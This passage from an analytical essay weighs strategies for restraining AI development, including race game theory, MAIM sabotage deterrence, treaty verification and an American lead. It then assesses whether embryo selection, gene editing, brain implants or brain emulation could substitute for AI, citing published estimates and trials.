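Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that leaders have misjudged the payoffs. A mutual race is worth less than it seems, because haste makes catastrophe more likely and leaves less time for safety research. Winning may also be worth less, since a country may not be able to dominate the world if its rival's AI is only slightly weaker. In the example above, if racing alone and surviving were worth 7 instead of 10, racing alone would stop being the better choice once the risk of catastrophe reached 29 per cent. They then raise the value of mutual restraint until the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. This step is less convincing, because it depends on cooperation reducing the risks, which is part of what sceptics doubt.

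The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the risk is 60 per cent with one racer and 90 per cent with two, a state does better to stay out even after its rival has started, because its expected payoff is 0.8 if it abstains and 0.5 if it joins. So a state that thinks racing is very dangerous might hold back even if its rival does not.

### Could the threat of sabotage replace trust?

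The threat of sabotage might restrain states even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They expected each side to threaten to sabotage the other's project before that happened, which would deter both from trying to build superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could be covert interference, an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, a physical strike on a data centre.

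In the two-state example with a 20 per cent risk, suppose that successful sabotage comes before any catastrophe and leaves both states with their payoffs from mutual restraint, except that the racer loses 1. Sabotage would then deter a lone racer only if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that it would be that reliable, and argues that the red lines are unclear and nobody can monitor them. With such high stakes and so much uncertainty, a government could also quickly change its mind about striking.

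Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage can't destroy a better algorithm, so deterrence would buy time at best. As data centres became harder to hack, missiles might be the only threat left, and a government might fire at a site it wrongly suspected. Deterrence also works only if the other side knows about the threat and believes it. They leave open whether deterrence is more dangerous than an unrestrained race, which could also lead to a nuclear crisis.

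*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against such criticism and stresses that it needs stabilising measures. It makes a good point that capable states are likely to consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and MIRI credits the original proposal for recognising this. The threat of sabotage therefore seems more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement. Plan A, the proposal for joint American and Chinese supervision, would make a similar threat more predictable by placing each country's data centres within the other's reach.

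### Can inspection make a state less safe?

A state must be able to detect a rival's AI project to deter it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Inspection would help, but it creates another problem.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection must reveal enough to prove a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions. They trace this problem through interwar rivalries, the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War.

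Verifying limits on AI could create severe security risks. Inspectors who confirm that a cluster is not training a forbidden model might also learn its owner's best methods and security weaknesses. MIRI's draft treaty requires a register of chip locations, which would also serve as a list of targets if both governments are considering sabotage. In Gan's model of a joint pause, doubling the cost of monitoring made cooperation impossible, and a government would have to count the risk of exposing this information as part of that cost.

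However, inspectors may not need to see much. A limit on training depends mainly on how many chips there are and what kind of work they do, so inspectors can check compliance without reading a company's code. Some designers propose hashing network traffic and rerunning selected work in a neutral facility, which would reveal less than an ordinary inspection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this kind of minimal disclosure a central research challenge. Hashing doesn't hide the location of a large data centre, but satellites can usually find one anyway. Disclosure is a bigger problem for small hidden clusters and for research, where inspectors would have to look in places a state has good reason to keep private.

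### Should America keep its lead instead?

Some people think staying far ahead is the best way to make room for caution. Ferguson reports that on 14 May 2026 Anthropic urged the United States to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic claimed that with stronger restrictions America could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to six each year, an 11-fold advantage equals a lead of roughly 16 to 26 months, which is consistent with the lead Anthropic proposed.

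The race models give this argument some support. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capabilities are known, the leader is more careful the further ahead it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a laggard that is not very capable will not deploy such a technology unless it catches up. In Gan's model, a country six months ahead can pause alone for up to a year before its rival overtakes it.

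But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to be careful. In May, Trump instead cited America's lead as a reason to postpone even a voluntary review. A lead is also hard to keep while spies can steal models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a determined, well-resourced state.

A large lead could also provoke the country that is behind. Ferguson fears that China, expecting an American cyberattack, might move first against Taiwan to gain control of TSMC's chip factories. It might do this without invading, by starting to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging America to resist. This is one historian's judgement about Chinese leaders, but it shows why the benefits of a lead depend on enmity. In an earlier model cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap between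 rivals lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

Ferguson would prefer an arms control agreement now. The Soviet Union waited to negotiate until it had nearly caught up, but he thinks China has reason to negotiate while it is behind, because it is vulnerable. Chris McGuire's point that China still expects to catch up suggests that it has reason to wait. America could make an agreement more attractive by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. America could likewise offer to relax some chip controls in exchange for verified limits on frontier training. It would then be using its lead to obtain restraint, but it would have to accept that the lead might shrink.

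### Would a slower path leave enough to share?

The case for restraint is much easier to make if holding back means giving up little. When the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, a Semafor columnist argued that existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately. Daniel Kokotajlo told him that the project's members were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people could enjoy the abundance only if they avoided the risks.

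The result of the two-state example depends heavily on this claim, because the example assumes that mutual restraint is worth as much to each state as a race that both survive. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each state, a state would gain by racing alone up to a 70 per cent risk of catastrophe, instead of 50 per cent. Below a 40 per cent risk, both states would prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, and more trust or verification would not change that.

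The columnist gives no estimate of the gains, but the general idea is plausible. Companies usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, and a firm that has barely begun to use today's models could keep improving for a long time without better ones. It is less clear that the companies building AI would earn enough. Investors who need trillions of dollars in revenue are probably counting on much more capable systems, so a pause could ruin some of those who paid for the data centres even if it left society richer.

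A government's answer also depends on how heavily it discounts the future. At 5 per cent a year, a ten-year delay cuts the present value of superintelligence by 39 per cent. If the delay lowered the risk of catastrophe from 50 to 10 per cent, it would still be worthwhile, even without counting gains from existing AI in the meantime. If it lowered the risk only from 20 to 5 per cent, it would be worthwhile only if those interim gains made up the difference.

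Growth from existing AI would also make an agreement harder to keep. The columnist acknowledges that this growth requires more data centres, and the extra chips would leave less time to respond to a breach. A cap on chip production would avoid this, but it would also sacrifice some of the growth that might persuade governments to sign.

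## Could genetic enhancement of humans take AI's place?

Limits on chips and training would do little to stop the genetic route to greater-than-human intelligence. This route, called reprogenetics, uses genetic selection or editing in reproduction to influence children's traits. Parents can already pay for a weak form of it, choosing among a handful of embryos. Stronger forms would involve choosing among hundreds of embryos, repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory, or changing many genes at once. As far as anyone knows, no child has been born by any of these stronger methods.

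### How embryo selection works

Thousands of genetic variants affect how people do on IQ tests, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers look for these variants by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. A polygenic score adds up the variants in one person's DNA, weighting each by how strongly it was associated with higher or lower results. Researchers usually judge a score by how much of the variance in IQ it explains. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, and one SD on an IQ test is 15 points.

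Embryo selection applies such scores during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs and reads DNA from a few cells of each embryo. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The embryos differ because each inherits a random half of each parent's genes. This shuffling produces about half of the genetic variance in the whole population. Differences between families make up the other half, and parents can't exploit those by choosing among their own embryos.

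The expected gain is the spread of predicted scores among sibling embryos, multiplied by how far the best of several random draws usually lies above the average:

$$\text{gain} = 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}} \times m(n)$$

Here *R*² is the share of IQ variance that the score explains, and *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten embryos, *m* is 1.54. If the score explains 10 per cent of the variance, the expected gain is 15 × √(0.10/2) × 1.54, or about 5 IQ points over an embryo chosen at random.

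A better score or more embryos would increase this gain, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the gain from ten embryos would require either a score that explains four times as much variance or nearly 600 embryos with the same score. The table applies the formula to several scores.

| Score | Variance explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score, 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 6.7 points |
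| Example above | 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| One critic's ceiling | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| Proprietary score, corrected for test error | 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 14.4 |
| Implied by Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 22.8 |

### How good are the scores?

The best-known early estimate was much larger than anything parents can get today. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that predicted IQ would vary among siblings with an SD of 7.5 points. In their simulation, the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points, according to a blogger's account, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). By the formula, an SD that large requires a score that explains half of all variance in IQ. Shulman and Bostrom were estimating what selection could do once genetics had matured. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant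 but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

Five years later, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested embryo selection with an existing polygenic score in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They took the DNA of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests, paired the genomes at random to make 500 simulated couples, and generated ten virtual embryos for each couple. The score explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. Selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos produced an average gain of about 3 IQ points. Selecting from five, a typical number for an IVF cycle, produced a gain of about 2.5.

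Individual results would vary widely around these averages. Karavani and colleagues also considered average parents using a better score, one that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, to choose among ten embryos. The chosen child's expected IQ would be about 106, but the 95 per cent range would be 88 to 125, and the child would have roughly a one-in-four chance of being below average. They also looked at 28 large families with adult children. For height, which scores predict much better than IQ, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the family's average, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

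The top-scoring embryo may also not survive freezing, fail to implant or be miscarried. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, modelled these losses for two groups of real IVF patients. A score that in theory gained about 3 points from ten embryos gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points for these patients.

Commercial scores now appear to be considerably better. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the company Herasight has begun selling an IQ predictor worth six to nine extra points and has accused its competitor Nucleus of making misleading predictions. The formula gives about the same gain for parents with six to twenty embryos who use a score that explains 20 per cent of the variance.

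Some peer-reviewed evidence supports a score that strong. The developers of one proprietary predictor tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Embryo selection compares potential siblings, so a score must predict differences within families, not just pick out people who grew up in favourable circumstances. The score's correlation with results on a short reasoning test was 0.36, which corresponds to 13 per cent of the variance and a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. But the test has only 13 questions, and people often get different results when they retake it. Correcting for this error raised the correlation with underlying ability to 0.46. Combining that figure with a smaller American sample gave 0.45, or 20 per cent of the variance.

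This correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability and not the luck of one short test. But it raises the estimated gain by more than a quarter and depends on a single estimate of the test's reliability, although the developers got similar answers by two other methods. Their secrecy is a larger problem, because they withheld their algorithm for commercial reasons. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the algorithm. The journal published the paper without it, and the editors acknowledged that nobody could independently verify how much variance the score predicts.

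*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, argues that selection for IQ will never be very effective. It cites a large study of siblings which found that common genetic variants explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, so even a perfect score based on these variants would gain only about 6 points when choosing among ten embryos. The proprietary result conflicts with this less than it seems to, because it was 13 per cent before correction for test error, and the same correction would raise the 14 per cent limit. If the tests behind that limit were as unreliable as the one in UK Biobank, the true limit would be about 23 per cent, and choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 8 points. Scores that included rare variants might do better.

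Companies are selling these tests with little evidence about actual children. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic embryo screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the first baby screened this way was born in mid-2020, so the oldest of these children are only about six. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, Martschenko and Trejo (2026) report that at least Nucleus and Herasight offer embryo testing for intelligence, and that scientists have not agreed on how accurate a score must be before it is used. Scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry.

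Parents may also not want to select only for IQ. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 simulations, notes that selecting for several traits reduces the gain in each, and that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. But many variants linked to intelligence are also associated with better health, so a combined score could avoid some of the harm.

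### More embryos, more generations

The supply of eggs is the tightest limit on embryo selection. In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) would remove that limit by making eggs or sperm from ordinary cells. Technicians would turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells, multiply them, and turn those into eggs, perhaps hundreds at a time. Researchers have made steady progress, mainly in rats and mice. In 2016 and 2017, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that IVG was more than five years away, and clinics still cannot offer it. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls IVG a priority, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

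Even with IVG, parents would gain less than they might expect from so many embryos. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by advocates of genetic enhancement, estimates that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above the parents'. The formula gives the same result for a score that explains 14 per cent of the variance. IVG would also help if the best embryo failed, since the third- or fourth-best of 500 is nearly as good. But someone would have to pay to test all 500, and someone would have to show that children from laboratory-made eggs stay healthy for life.

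Iterated embryo selection could add much more. Technicians would choose the highest-scoring embryos from several families, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make a second generation of embryos, and repeat, with nobody born until the last round. Shulman and Bostrom thought each new set of eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less. If every round added the 5 points of the earlier example, six rounds would add 30 points, or 2 SD, in about three years.

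In practice, later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up the genetic differences it depends on. Most genetic scores also rely on markers that sit near the variants affecting the trait, and each round of genetic shuffling separates some markers from those variants. Breeders would need many unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding, so the child would be less closely related to the couple who raised it, which might put many parents off. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a rough guess of $1 million to $100 million for the first such embryos, though a programme could spread the cost over many children. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is producing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

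When researchers using UK Biobank data separated the effect of a child's own genes on IQ from the effects associated with the parents' genes, the two correlated at about −0.59. Variants associated with higher IQ in their carriers tended to be associated with lower IQ in the carriers' children, apart from the effect of the genes the children inherited. Bias in who volunteers for such studies may explain part of this, but the researchers' simulations of that bias did not produce so strong an effect. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* treats the result mainly as a sign of how poorly anyone understands polygenic scores. Misunderstanding a score matters little for a gain of 5 IQ points, but it could matter a great deal after ten rounds of selection.

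### Editing many genes

Advocates expect more from editing than from embryo selection, and a coin-toss model illustrates why. Suppose a trait depends on the number of heads in 10,000 tosses, each counting equally. The average is 5,000 heads and the standard deviation (SD) is 50. A parent who selects among embryos is choosing among totals that are all fairly close to 5,000. An editor who could turn just 100 tails into heads would raise the total by 2 SD, without needing many embryos.

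Real genes are harder to edit. A polygenic score can predict well from a marker that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with a variant that does, and editing the marker would achieve nothing. If editors picked the right variant only half the time, 100 edits would have the effect of 50. Each edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere in the cell, and the risk grows with the number of edits. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* listed both problems a decade ago, when editing was limited to a few changes at once. Anomaly told SynBioBeta that editing many genes together "may be quite a few years away", and he expects embryo selection to be the main practical method until then. Herasight sells embryo selection, so he has an interest in saying this, but companies in this business have more often erred towards optimism.

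### Would the gains keep adding up?

Some advocates think reprogenetics as a whole is very likely to be able to add 2 standard deviations to a child's intelligence in the first generation, and fairly likely to be able to add 3 to 6 or more. A gain of 2 standard deviations would raise an IQ of 100 to 130, and a gain of 6 would raise it to 190. The selection that clinics offer now can't produce such gains, which would require iterated selection, extensive editing or something equally powerful.

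These figures assume that the effects of good variants keep adding up. Within the ordinary range they mostly seem to, which is why a simple sum can predict anything. But in the coin example, turning over every remaining tail would add 5,000 heads, or 100 SD, and nobody believes that the equivalent IQ of 1,600 means anything. The gains must level off at some point, but the evidence doesn't show where.

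How far genetic enhancement can raise intelligence probably depends on what the variants do. Some are slightly damaging mutations, and removing them might help until none were left. Others may make the brain larger or better supplied with energy, which could keep helping beyond the normal range or run into physical limits. Many variants may instead adjust a setting in the brain, such as how readily connections change. A person whose setting is a little too low benefits from variants that raise it, but someone with every such variant might overshoot the best value and be worse off. If most variants work this way, a child designed with the highest possible genetic score might be ill or disabled instead of brilliant.

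People alive today can't provide much evidence about very large IQ gains. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations (SD) above average, but only about one in a billion is at least 6 SD above, or around eight people alive today. IQ tests cannot reliably identify them. A gain of 2 SD seems plausible if the laboratory methods work, because it would leave most children in a range that already includes many healthy people, but a gain of 6 SD is a guess because there is almost no precedent for such people.

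### The 25-year wait

A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. Some people do important research earlier, but few are likely to change a whole field while still at school. This lag applies to every method that works on embryos, and advances in genetics cannot shorten it.

The more powerful methods would take longer to contribute to research. If in vitro gametogenesis worked in people by 2036 and iterated selection by 2040, the first children would be born around 2044, after three years of laboratory breeding, and would begin research in 2069, at about age 25. The 2036 and 2040 dates are invented but not pessimistic. A careful society would also want to see whether those children were healthy before producing many more, which could add another decade or two. Laboratories can compress several generations of selection into a few years, but researchers can't learn how an unusual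 genome affects adults until the children grow up.

AI agreements are unlikely to last long enough to close this gap. In the base case of Gan's model of a joint pause, cooperation fails after 19 months. A child conceived on the day the pause began would then be ten months old. If a treaty lasted as long as New START, a child conceived on its first day would be 14 when it ended. Under Plan A, superintelligence arrives around 2040, when a child conceived today would be about 13.

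Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, and some advocates hoped to do it by delivering gene editors to the brain. One advocate who proposed this now considers the proposal "very overly optimistic" and doubts that it could work without big breakthroughs in editing and in getting the editors into cells. The brain has tens of billions of neurons, whereas an embryo starts as a single cell. Much of the brain's development is also finished by adulthood, so some edits might come too late to help. The advocate still favours a huge research effort but thinks engineering embryos is much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades. This change of mind deserves some weight because the advocate wanted the idea to succeed.

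### What could a few thousand enhanced people do?

Suppose that by 2090 there are 5,000 enhanced adults, each with an IQ of 160. If IQ is normally distributed, roughly 250,000 people alive today already score that high, so the programme would have added 2 per cent to their number. The enhanced adults might add more than 2 per cent to what the group achieves, since many of today's 250,000 never had a good education and most do not work in research. But a government that wanted more brilliant scientists could get them sooner by finding and educating the people it already has.

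If the 5,000 had IQs of 190, there would be hundreds of times more people at that level than there are today. They might solve problems in mathematics or medicine that no one else has been able to solve. The transition would then arguably have begun. This is the case that justifies calling genetic enhancement a rival to AI, and it depends on gains near the top of the advocates' range.

Even then, these people would lack some of advanced AI's most important abilities. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, together they would do 10 million hours of research. A data centre that ran 100,000 copies of an equally capable AI around the clock would do 876 million. Its owner could double that by buying more chips, and could give every copy any skill that one copy had learned. Enhanced people would have to learn for themselves, and a new generation would take another 25 years. Genetic enhancement therefore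 seems very unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion.

The limits of enhanced people also make them less dangerous than AI. Nobody could steal an enhanced person's mind and run it on a secret cluster, and no company could own an enhanced person. They would grow up in families, have legal rights and want many different things, so if a state paid for 5,000 of them, most might not want to work on its weapons. They could also hold public office and take responsibility for decisions in ways that people might never accept from a machine. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good intentions, though, and a small enhanced elite with common interests could become politically dangerous.

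Modest enhancement might matter more if large numbers of parents used it. A 5-point rise in average IQ, with the same spread, would nearly triple the number of people above 145, from 1,350 to about 3,800 in every million children. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that probably no more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant. Most parents who do use it have only a few embryos to choose from.

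Genetic enhancement could raise or lower the odds of getting safe AI before unsafe AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggests that iterated selection might be one of only two ways to enhance human intelligence enough to change those odds, the other being brain emulation. It leaves open whether the change would be for the better. Smarter people might be wiser about the danger, but they might also speed up AI development more than safety work, because AI development is easier to divide among many researchers.

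Genetic enhancement is not a substitute for AI on the timescale most negotiators have in mind. AI may bring about the transition by the 2040s, but embryo selection will have produced only a few slightly more able students by then. An AI treaty lasting ten or fifteen years would expire before any strongly enhanced person had started work. A halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, however, could last for decades. If it held until the 2090s and the laboratory methods worked, enhanced people might by then be doing much of the best scientific work, including work on how to end the halt safely. The governments that signed such a treaty would have time to decide how far to let enhancement go, since each generation would take 25 years to grow up.

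## Could brain–computer interfaces or brain emulation take AI's place?

An enhanced child needs about 25 years to grow up and start doing research, but an implant might enhance an adult in an afternoon, and a computer could copy an emulated brain as easily as any other program. If either technology raised intelligence far enough, it could bring about the transition while even a short AI treaty was still in force. Neither is close. Implants help paralysed people type and speak, and as of 2025 the largest fully mapped brain was a fruit fly's.

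### Reading signals from the brain

Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses. An implanted BCI picks up these pulses through electrodes placed close to the neurons, usually in the parts of the brain that control movement. Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, places its implant in the skull and uses a robot to insert flexible threads of electrodes into the brain (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

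Software then translates the pulses into commands or words. To train it, the user typically attempts a series of known movements or sentences while a computer records the brain activity, and the software learns which patterns go with which attempt. It then looks for those patterns when the user tries to move a cursor or say something new. It can also predict the next word and correct errors, much as a phone does. This works for paralysed people because their brains still produce the signals, even though their muscles no longer respond.

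More than 30 people in the United States, Canada and Britain have received Neuralink's implant. On 25 November 2026 the company announced that American regulators had approved a larger trial, called LINK, for people severely paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The trial will test whether they can control digital devices by thought, and whether this makes them more independent in daily life, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The company has not said how many people will take part.

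Neuralink's implant is unlikely to be on sale before 2030. Participants should expect to commit about 24 months to the trial, and regulators may then need 12 to 18 months to review an application, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). Reliability is also a concern, because some of the implant's threads pulled back within weeks of the first participant's surgery, leaving him with fewer working electrodes. Neuralink changed how it processed the signals and reported that his performance improved.

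Paradromics, an American competitor, implanted its first long-term device in June 2026, in a woman in her sixties whose motor neuron disease makes her speech hard to understand. In September Paradromics (2026) announced that she had used it to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The report covers only one participant and comes from the company itself. Recruitment for the trial has since opened nationwide.

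Other developers want to avoid piercing the brain. Synchron threads its electrodes through a blood vessel, which simplifies the surgery but leaves the electrodes further from individual neurons. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, has said it wants to use ultrasound and molecules instead of electrodes. Chinese teams have tested their own implants in paralysed people. All these trials aim to restore lost abilities, and they provide no evidence that an implant makes anyone more intelligent.

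### Would a faster connection make people smarter?

Musk has said that Neuralink is meant to let people live in symbiosis with AI through a high-bandwidth connection, because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quantify Bostrom's objection that the eyes already take in information faster than the rest of the brain can process it.

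They measured human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. The cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

People seem to take in useful information about as slowly as they act on it, so slow fingers don't explain the difference. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorize which of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements he had been given, or about 12 bits a second.

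The table gives some of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected, with two experimental implants for comparison. The speech implant reached 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second if each character again carries one bit.

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
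| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Writing with an implant (2021) | 1.5 |
| Speaking with an implant (2023) | About 5 |

Brain implants have improved, and better ones will probably reach the speed of ordinary speech. That would greatly help people who cannot talk, but it would give a healthy person little more than a microphone does. Zheng and Meister suggest that Elon Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second.

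The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. The rates it is based on vary tenfold, partly because researchers count bits differently. English at a comfortable narration speed is 13 bits a second by the method used for the typist, whereas the study of 17 languages found 39. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, summarises the evidence as a limit of less than 50 bits a second. Even 50 is a tiny fraction of what the eyes take in.

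A more serious criticism is that the estimate leaves out unconscious processes such as walking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The omission matters for controlling a robotic body, which may need far more than 10 bits a second, but it matters much less for speeding up thought.

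Paradromics also objects that simple choices in a laboratory miss the richness of experience. Zheng and Meister reply that much of this richness is an illusion, since dinner guests who close their eyes can recall little of the scene in front of them. But this doesn't show how much goes on in the mind without reaching behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the estimates come from people acting through their natural bodies, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings remains possible.

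Even if such a stream exists, reading it might not help much. Jiang distinguishes the signals an implant can record from those that software can decode, and both from what a person means to express. The brain may prepare several words before settling on one, and a person may imagine a sentence but decide not to say it. Paradromics says it has found distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech. A device that read imagined speech would need the user to confirm what to send, which would limit its speed.

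More fundamentally, bits per second do not measure intelligence. A chess move carries only a few bits whether it is brilliant or terrible. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a faster connection would add little, but not that changing how the brain works would add little. A device that greatly improved memory or concentration might make someone much more capable without speeding up communication.

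Jiang says electrical stimulation might speed up learning but probably could not install a physical skill. Brain activity copied from a pianist would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and habits. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on human thought. He also said that nobody knows why the limit exists, which is a reason not to be too sure that it is permanent.

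### Why Plan A leaves implants out

A reader of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, asked what had happened to Neuralink and Merge Labs. The reader argued that if brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) could raise intelligence by 3 to 4 standard deviations, they would transform the world even without further progress in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect BCIs to have such a large effect, and that he would probably have written a different scenario if he did. An advocate of genetic enhancement agreed that BCIs probably wouldn't do that much.

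A gain of 3 to 4 standard deviations would be 45 to 60 IQ points, and the trials so far have given no evidence of a gain that large. Kokotajlo's answer is a judgement about future devices, but the evidence supports that judgement better than it supports the reader's premise.

The reader then raised a broader and better objection, that Plan A ignores what other fields might achieve during a decade with powerful AI. The scenario's expert-level AIs, available from 2035, would surely help design better implants, but they could not make volunteers heal faster or quickly show whether a device was safe after years in the brain. Paradromics plans to follow its first participant for six years. A similar trial that began in 2035 would end after the scenario's superintelligence arrives in 2040.

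### Implants that connect people to AI

An implant could give its user direct access to an AI system without changing the brain's own abilities. Paradromics says its technology will eventually power "direct AI interaction", and Musk's talk of symbiosis implies something similar. The person and the AI together might then be far more capable than the person alone.

If a brain–computer interface (BCI) connects a person to an AI, most of the added intelligence would come from the AI. If a treaty capped AI at today's level, someone with an implant could consult the same permitted models as someone with a phone, perhaps a little faster and more conveniently. Without a cap, the AI could become superintelligent whether or not anyone had an implant. The limits on AI would largely determine what the person and the AI could do together, so this kind of BCI is not really a separate route to the transition.

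An implant also wouldn't do much to help people keep up with advanced AI. If an AI produced a 100,000-word explanation of its plans, a person would need between three and five hours to read it at the rates in the table, assuming one bit per character. Sending the text straight to the brain would save time only if the brain could understand it faster.

A treaty could limit this kind of enhancement while leaving medical implants alone. Decoding requires AI, and Paradromics announced in November 2026 that it would build Nvidia's computing technology into its system to reduce delays in restored speech. But the models can be small. A hypothetical decoder with 100 million parameters trained on a billion samples would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, using the standard rule of six operations per parameter per sample. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use more than 10,000 times as much without permission.

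### Scan, reconstruct, simulate

Brain emulation would be a separate route to machine intelligence, because the emulated mind would already be intelligent and would not have to be trained from scratch.

To scan a brain, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces every neuron and its connections, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome. To simulate the brain, researchers represent each neuron and connection with equations, run the network on a computer, and connect it to a real or virtual body.

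The wiring diagram does not specify everything the equations need, such as how readily each neuron fires, so researchers also want recordings of the living brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes progress in both mapping the wiring and recording activity.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete nervous systems | About half of the neurons |
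| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains, female and male | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged several times; corrections continuing | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1 per cent |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

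Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain, with about 86 billion, would cost $8.6 trillion. The price per neuron would have to fall nearly 900-fold to map a human brain for $10 billion. Both would probably cost more than these estimates today, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. But AI has already cut the cost of correcting errors, and a method that expands the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it might reduce the cost further.

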